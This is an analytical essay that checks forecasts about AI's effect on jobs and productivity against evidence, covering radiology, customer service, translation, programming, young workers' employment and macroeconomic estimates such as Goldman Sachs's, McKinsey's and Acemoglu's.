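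In May 2026 the recruiting site RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology residency places (training posts for new specialists) in 2025. The open jobs equal about six years of new trainees, although radiologists changing employers will fill many of them.

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years, but caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

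AI may still have affected jobs. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so demand for scans would have risen anyway, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. But the forecast was that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and they are struggling to find enough.

If the United States had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, the shortage would be much worse. A radiology residency usually takes five or six years, so the last trainees would have finished in 2021 or 2022. Assuming 1,000 new radiologists a year, the country would now have 4,000 to 5,000 fewer radiologists. Hospitals would have needed trained people even if AI had improved as fast as Hinton expected. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough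 to notice the machine's mistakes.

Some radiologists made better forecasts. In September 2017, Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland said he expected the number of radiologists to grow (Fischer and Chamoff, 2017, *AI*). He also thought the profession would need about five years just to start working out how to use the new tools.

### How well AI reads scans

On a narrow reading, Hinton's claim about performance came true quickly. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Many later tools have matched or beaten radiologists at finding one condition in one type of image.

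These tools often do worse at hospitals whose scans they weren't trained on. According to Mousa, accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Among the tools from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

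Newer models have the same problem. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centers, tested a report-writing model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays. The model detected only 62.6% of the lung nodules in SimonMed's patients. Further training on more than 150,000 of the company's own exams raised this to 80.8%, roughly halving the number of missed nodules, with a modest increase in false alarms. A small hospital may not have that many suitable exams.

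Good results in experiments have also failed to carry over to clinics. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2010 radiologists were using such software on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 had already found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

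Part of the problem was that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without them found 68%. Many seemed to assume that a film without marks was clear.

The best evidence that newer tools help in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. In 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two breast screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

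*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
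| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screenings, because the first screening missed it or because it grew quickly. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result narrowly rules out a 20% increase but doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

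Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI support increased cancer detection by 29% and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. But the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which suggests that some of the extra detections helped patients.

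MASAI is strong evidence that AI can improve screening and save work, but it doesn't show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. The saving came mostly from replacing two readings with one, so the same arrangement would save much less work in American clinics, which normally use only one reader.

General-purpose models did poorly on difficult cases in 2025. In Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 hard cases from several types of scan, qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro outscored the trainees a few months later, with about 51%, and the models of late 2026 are probably better still.

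Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested specialized software from the equipment maker Hologic and 108 specialists on 75 difficult mammograms. The software did about as well as the specialists but raised more false alarms, according to Hologic's own account in the Fierce Biotech article *Hologic mammography studies show promise of AI in breast cancer detection*.

The boldest claims are about models that draft a report on the whole scan. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* described a test on more than 237,000 X-ray and CT exams that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of the findings without knowing whether a person or the model had made them. Across 50 conditions, the model raised the number of confirmed findings by about 40% on average.

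That is an impressive number, and hiding the source of each finding from the reviewers was a good precaution. But Mosaic tested its own product, and a radiologist may leave a minor finding out of a report because it won't affect treatment. The 40% also measures only what the model added, not what it missed, so it doesn't show how the model would do alone.

A tool that beats radiologists on average may still work better alongside a radiologist. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a radiologist would catch 90% of the nodules the tool missed, and together they would find 99.5%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some nodules are hard for both to detect, and because radiologists may stop looking carefully once they trust the tool.

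### Reading without a radiologist

A few tools already work without a doctor looking at the image. In the United States, IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The patient must be an adult with no previous diagnosis of such damage, and the software must reject poor photographs and refer the patient to a specialist.

European regulators have allowed similar software in radiology itself. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays. In September 2026 Vara, a German company, received certification to report on normal breast screenings in 32 European countries with no radiologist checking them, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

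Certification allows clinics to use the software, but they may be slow to adopt it. Almost all screening results are normal. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed later. Software that could safely clear half of the normal scans would therefore remove nearly half of the work.

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed something similar for mammograms and X-rays, with AI reading the images first and radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* quotes him as saying that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulations. He asked other hospital executives whether they should press New York State to change its rules. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported that Jack Brunner,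 the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful.

Companies also still need federal clearance. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company, planned to demonstrate autonomous chest X-ray reading in Chicago at the end of November but was only planning to seek FDA clearance for some of its applications.

### Why better tools didn't cut jobs

Radiology has far more AI tools than any other branch of medicine. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 radiology entries among the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list up to December 2025. But most of the radiology tools look for a single finding in one type of image, and about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Even Qure.ai, which calls its platform the most comprehensive for chest care, had FDA clearance for only slightly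 more than 40 findings by November 2026 (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026).

A tool that looks for only one finding may save almost no time. Even if it correctly reports that a head scan shows no bleeding, a radiologist still has to check the scan for tumors and fractures. The tool can also add work because somebody has to check everything it flags, as Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). For example, a hypothetical tool might catch 95% of cases of a disease and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, it would flag about 59 people, about 50 of them healthy.

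The models that draft whole reports should reduce this problem. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two of them, including one from Aidoc (2026). That status speeds up review but isn't an approval, and both companies expect a radiologist to check the draft.

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing other work. If AI halved the reading time, it would save 18% of a radiologist's total time, so each radiologist could handle about 22% more work (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22). At the growth rate of 2018 to 2025, caseloads would rise enough to absorb that whole saving in about six years.

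Companies report smaller gains. Mosaic says its model raised radiologists' efficiency by 27% on CT scans. If that means 27% more scans per hour, the time per scan falls by about 21%, which saves less than 8% of total working time. Growing caseloads would offset that saving in a little over two years.

The 36% figure is a weak point in this argument because it comes from an old study of hospital staff. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, halving the reading time would save 45% of the day, and the workload would have to rise by 82% to fill the time saved.

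US rules keep a doctor involved even when software reads scans well. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. To get FDA clearance for a tool that assists a doctor, a company must show that the tool performs as well as those already on sale. For a tool that works alone, the company must also prove that the software will reject any scan it can't handle. Retraining a model requires a new approval, so the tools in hospitals tend to be older than the best available.

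Hospitals also need somebody to be liable for mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payments, and one software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. One of them, Berkley, calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company that makes IDx-DR addresses this by agreeing to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they followed the instructions.

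Finally, doctors order more scans when results come faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%, and whole-body CT scans, once used only for exceptional injuries, became common. The switch to digital is the closest precedent for what AI might do, though it doesn't explain all of the increase, because scanners also improved during those years.

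### Is replacement only delayed?

Hinton's defenders can say that radiologists have kept their jobs because of payment rules and insurance contracts, which governments and companies can change. Models that read whole scans are improving, and Vara's certification shows that regulators will sometimes accept software working alone. The shortage could also make automation easier, because hospitals with thousands of vacancies can automate a lot of reading without dismissing anyone, so employment would be one of the last things to fall.

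That is a good reason to expect the claim about reading to come true eventually. But Hinton's original forecast still failed, since he gave dates and called the result obvious. His factor of three implies a new forecast of about 2031, which should be judged separately then. In his 2025 correction, he expects radiologists and AI to work together rather than AI to replace radiologists.

Gans thinks other jobs are probably safer than they looked, because many people treated radiologists as an early warning and radiologists still have jobs. But few other occupations have a rule that nobody gets paid without a practitioner's signature, so the survival of radiologists' jobs is weaker evidence than he suggests.

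Whether jobs fall by 2031 depends heavily on how much of the work is reading images. Suppose AI did all the reading by then, while caseloads and radiologists' other duties grew by about 19%, in line with recent growth. If reading is 36% of the job, hospitals would need 0.64 × 1.19 ≈ 76% as many radiologists as today, and if it is 60%, they would need fewer than half as many.

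## Customer service agents, translators and programmers

The payment and insurance rules that help keep radiologists employed do little to protect customer service agents, translators and programmers, because most of their work doesn't need a licensed person's signature. They also mostly read and write text, which language models do well. Their jobs are therefore a fairer test than radiology of whether AI replaces workers when few rules prevent it.

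### Customer service

The technology advisory firm Gartner (2022) forecast that conversational AI would cut contact centers' labor costs by $80 billion in 2026. It estimated that the world had about 17 million contact center agents. CIO Dive reported that Gartner also expected AI to automate 10% of agent interactions by 2026, up from about 1.6%.

These numbers don't fit together well. If automating a tenth of the interactions saves $80 billion, all the agents cost about $800 billion, or $47,000 each. That is close to an American salary, but many of the world's agents work in countries such as India and the Philippines, where pay is far lower. Nobody publishes a worldwide total of the savings, so the forecast can't be checked directly, but it looks much too high. Gartner (2025) reported in December that only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced their staff because of AI.

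Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, made the best-known claim about a single company. Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

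If 700 agents shared 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 150 per working day. At 11 minutes per chat, each agent would have to handle three or four at once, which is common in this job, so the claim is plausible. But the assistant presumably got the easier chats, the same bias that makes the telephone-banking milestone hard to judge. For example, if two-thirds of chats were easy and took agents 5 minutes each, and the rest took 23, the average would still be 11 minutes. An assistant that handled all the easy chats would then do only about 30% of the agents' work.

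Klarna partly reversed its plans a year later and emphasized that customers could always choose a human agent, according to CX Dive. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. But according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents by early 2026, while people served VIP customers and Klarna tested a pool of agents who log in when needed. Klarna seems to have overestimated how many customers would accept a machine, though it still routes most chats to the assistant.

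Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that by 2027 half of the organizations planning large cuts to their customer service staff would abandon those plans. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) added that half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire people by 2027 to do similar work under different job titles. Neither forecast is due yet, and both will be hard to check because few companies announce that they have dropped a plan or renamed an old job.

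Gartner (2026) also expects generative AI to become more expensive, at more than $3 per resolved problem by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects AI suppliers to stop subsidizing their prices and companies to use AI for more complicated problems. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly for years, so the forecast depends heavily on how complicated those problems are.

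Some companies did make large cuts. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells the AI agents he was praising, however, and it moved some of the staff to other work. Gartner (2026) found in April that 31% of service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the end of March 2027. That figure includes plans, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20% from December.

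The same survey found that 63% were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing everyone who left. This attracts less attention than layoffs but could eliminate more jobs. A contact center that loses 30% of its agents each year, which is not unusual, could halve its staff in two years without layoffs if it hired no replacements.

The United States still had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that number would fall only 5% by 2034. But employment of the youngest representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's launch, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

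### Translators

The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected that by 2024 AI would translate most kinds of text about as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages. Language models could do this for widely spoken languages by about then, so the forecast was roughly right, though it did not cover matching professional translators.

One measure of machine translation quality is how long a professional translator takes to correct a machine's draft. In 2022 the Italian company Translated reported that this time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds. Correcting another professional's translation takes about 1 second per word, and the company predicted that machine drafts would take no longer than that by about the end of the decade.

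Translators' jobs have not disappeared, contrary to some predictions. The United States had about 76,000 interpreters and translators in 2018 and 75,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau was also wrong to forecast growth of 19% between 2018 and 2028, and now projects only about 2% between 2024 and 2034.

These counts miss much of what has happened to translators. They include interpreters, who work with speech, often in courts and hospitals where a mistake can be serious. Many translators are freelancers, and a freelancer who loses half her clients still counts as one job. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

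Agencies now often send translators a machine's draft to correct and pay less per word for it. For example, a translator might once have earned $300 a day by translating 2,500 words at 12 cents each. If she now corrects 4,000 words a day at 6 cents each, she earns $240, which is 20% less for 60% more words, and the employment count stays the same.

Data from freelance websites fit this pattern. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that demand for freelance writing, translation and other skills that AI can replace fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. On one platform, the number of writing jobs fell 2% in the first four months, but writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2%.

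Machine translation probably also prevented some jobs from being created. In 2025 the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated that without machine translation, the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, which is more than a third of the current total. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate mainly reflects the effect of Google Translate, which was much less capable.

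### Programmers

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, meaning by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, by March 2026.

Both forecasts are unmet for the industry as a whole. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May. Both companies build leading models and use them heavily, so the average elsewhere was almost certainly lower. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% forecast had already come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. That is hard to reconcile with the later figure, unless he was using a different measure.

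Still, the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast of a slow rise would have been further off than Amodei's.

The shares are easy to misread, partly because each company chooses what to count. Anthropic's figure covers merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared code base. In 2024, Google researchers described one possible measure, which divides the characters programmers accept from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they type themselves. By that measure, a long, routine test file counts for far more than a two-line correction that took all day to find.

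A high share also doesn't show that people are writing less code. If AI writes A lines and people write H, then AI's share is

A / (A + H).

Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines of code a week by hand. If the programmers still write that much and AI adds another 4,000 lines, AI's share is 80%. The share is also 80% if the total stays at 1,000 lines and the programmers write only 200. The team may need more people to review the extra code in the first case, and fewer programmers in the second.

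Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job, as reading scans is only part of a radiologist's. If coding takes up 30% of a programmer's time and AI does 80% of it, the programmer saves at most 24% of the working week, and less after checking what the AI wrote. Amodei said in March 2025 that he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it, at least for a while.

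The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of software developers will grow by roughly 15% between 2024 and 2034, but this projection doesn't show whether employers still want beginners.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Amodei made a more direct forecast about jobs in May 2025, warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The forecast isn't due until May 2030, but economists have been looking for early signs.

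In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs.

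The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025. It appears in software development, customer support and other occupations, and excluding computer jobs hardly changes it. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Two patterns suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs has also fallen furthest in the states where people use Claude most.

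But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not measure AI's causal effect. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, before and after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
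| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have damaged the market for graduates. But the adjustment could remove some of AI's real effect, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

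Part of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points during the early pandemic, then fell by about 30, to about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that graduates began having trouble finding exposed jobs months before ChatGPT's release.

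The payroll sample does not represent the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about private-sector offices than about young workers in general. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, 19% is well below the half that Amodei warned about.

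*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as the main explanation. It argues that when people work from home, beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers prefer experienced staff. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work were first analysed separately, and a difference of two standard deviations between occupations on either measure predicted a fall of around five points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both measures were included in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

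The timing gives this explanation some support. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the junior share had already fallen about five points from its 2019 level by the time ChatGPT was released. Research by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), also points to remote work. He found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

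The two effects are hard to separate because they mostly fall on the same occupations. The rank correlation between them is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The result therefore depends heavily on exceptions such as bank tellers and receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure was still associated with slower employment growth for young people in jobs that can't be done remotely. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and identified junior workers by position and work history, while the payroll analysis used age.

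Lambert and Schindler measured only the balance between junior and senior hiring, and only up to 2025. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market. Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the big shift to working from home, although employers may have been slow to adjust. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but the evidence doesn't show whether AI accounts for most of the gap or a small part.

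A third group of studies looks at unemployment. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, said he was worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. In June, the unemployment rate was 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). But that comparison doesn't show whether graduates' position had changed.

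In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when they included people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, but they still found no significant increase. A small effect of AI would be hard to detect, because graduates' average unemployment in previous summers since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*.

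The lack of a spike is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. In the payroll sample, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022. An 11% fall in those groups removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, and 10% growth in the other occupations replaced about 4%, so overall employment in the age group was only about 2% lower.

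Comparing graduates with young people who have no degree could also hide an effect. If AI makes it harder for both groups to find work, the difference between their unemployment rates might not change. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the decline in exposed occupations fell on young workers without degrees. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree. The comparison with older graduates avoids this problem, and it showed no significant increase either.

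## Company-wide gains from generative AI

Companies that buy generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) hope to produce more, spend less or earn more overall, but faster work on individual tasks doesn't guarantee any of these. In 2023 banks and consultancies forecast gains worth trillions of dollars a year. By late 2026 most large companies used generative AI, but few could show much effect on their results. Most of the forecasts are for dates still to come, so small gains so far don't prove them wrong.

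### Which forecasts are due

Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* contains the best-known forecast, that the technology could add almost $7 trillion to the world's annual output over ten years. In the full report of March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues start the ten years when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than in 2023. They note that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after the inventions. They also left the AI gains out of the bank's baseline forecasts because the size and timing were too uncertain.

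The National (2023) reported in October that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to US growth before 2027. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the boost at 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, estimated that the technology could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across 63 business uses if companies put all of them into practice. The report gave no date for reaching that value. Its much more modest dated forecast was that generative AI could raise labor productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year through 2040.

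Of the forecasts in the table, only the one about adoption is due. Gartner (2023) expected more than 80% of enterprises to have used generative AI models or applications by 2026, up from under 5%.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: more than 80% of enterprises have used generative AI | 2026 | Probably met for large companies |
| Goldman Sachs: measurable effect on US GDP | 2027 | Not due |
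| Goldman Sachs: world GDP 7% higher | Ten years after half of businesses adopt | Not due |
| McKinsey: 0.1% to 0.6% a year on labor productivity | 2040 | Not due |
| McKinsey: $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year | None given | Cannot be judged |

The 7% figure depends heavily on assumptions about what AI can do. Hatzius and colleagues judged that 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in the O*NET database were open to automation, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Under these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of American work and would raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. If AI could only do level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost would be 0.3 percentage points. At level 6, which includes analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, it would be 2.9.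 Slower adoption would also reduce the yearly boost, to about a third if the gains were spread over 30 years.

### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large, representative sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Earlier figures of around 10% are not comparable with these because they came before the bureau broadened the question from producing goods and services to any part of the business. Comparing the old and new figures would wrongly suggest that adoption nearly doubled within weeks.

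Surveys of large companies give much higher numbers. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organization regularly used some kind of AI in at least one part of the business. Most American firms have only a few employees, and the Census figure counts a three-person plumbing firm the same as a bank with 50,000 staff. Gartner's customers are mostly large organizations, and a single application is enough to meet its condition. Its forecast therefore looks roughly right if "enterprises" means large companies, but far too high if it means all firms.

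The same difference affects when Goldman Sachs's ten-year period begins. At the recent rate of about six points a year, the Census figure would reach 50% in spring 2031, and the 7% gain would be due in 2041. By McKinsey's measure, companies passed 50% years ago. Goldman Sachs's historical comparison used the share of businesses, which supports the later date, but the bank didn't specify how much use would count as adoption.

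McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reported that 40% of surveyed companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

### The low forecast

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that went into it. His method relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes:

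productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

His inputs were as follows:

- AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labor costs on those tasks by 27%. Labor is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost would fall by about 14.4%.
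- 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate somewhat, because the experiments behind the 27% had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He hasn't changed his mind much since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his June 2026 estimate as roughly 0.55% over the next decade.

Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute its inputs. The table shows how much each input affects the result. The 50% exposure figure is close to a published estimate that includes software built on language models, while the doubled cost saving is only illustrative.

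| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI helps with 50% of tasks instead of 19.9% | 1.7% |
| Companies use AI for every task it could help with | 2.9% |
| The cost saving is twice as large | 1.3% |
| All three changes | 14% |

Exposure studies usually count a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) repeated Acemoglu's calculation using their own reading of the research. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists their estimates of AI's boost to annual growth as 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points, at least nine times his. The top of that range comes from a separate comparison with past technological revolutions. But *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that exposure measures what is technically possible, and cites research that found much less actual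 use in several occupations.

**Profitable tasks.** The 23% comes from a study of image-recognition systems, which companies often had to build for a single purpose at considerable expense. A chatbot subscription costs far less to try, so 23% is probably too low for text work. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's, identifies this discount as a main point of dispute. Anthropic's estimates run from 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Omitting the discount is also hard to defend, because it assumes that every company will use AI for every suitable task within ten years.

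Acemoglu's 27% cost saving is an average from experiments with early models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Those with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished acceptable work faster. Expert graders also rated their work higher. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali argues that Acemoglu was wrong to treat AI's abilities as fixed for a decade.

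Merali put the experimental results into Acemoglu's formula and got a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. The calculation is 19.9% of tasks × a 175.1% productivity gain × a 57% labor share. It leaves out the discount, which multiplies the result by 23% and would reduce it to under 5%. It also uses 175.1% as a cost saving, but a cost saving can't exceed 100%, so this figure has to be an increase in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, and using 64% as the cost saving reduces the 20% gain to about 7%. Applying the discount as well would leave less than 2%, which is still more than twice Acemoglu's figure.

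The same experiment gives some support to Acemoglu. On agentic tasks, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain in base pay per minute was less than a quarter of the gain on analysis and writing, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the agents of 2026 might help them much more. Better models also didn't improve people's finished work, although they produced better work unaided. Merali suggests that people stop once their work seems good enough.

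Haskel and Corrado found that forecasts of AI's effect on labor productivity ranged from 0.12 percentage points a year, based on Acemoglu's work, to 3.5 points, in a 2023 McKinsey estimate that covers more than generative AI. Estimates from other institutions lie between these extremes. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for total factor productivity.

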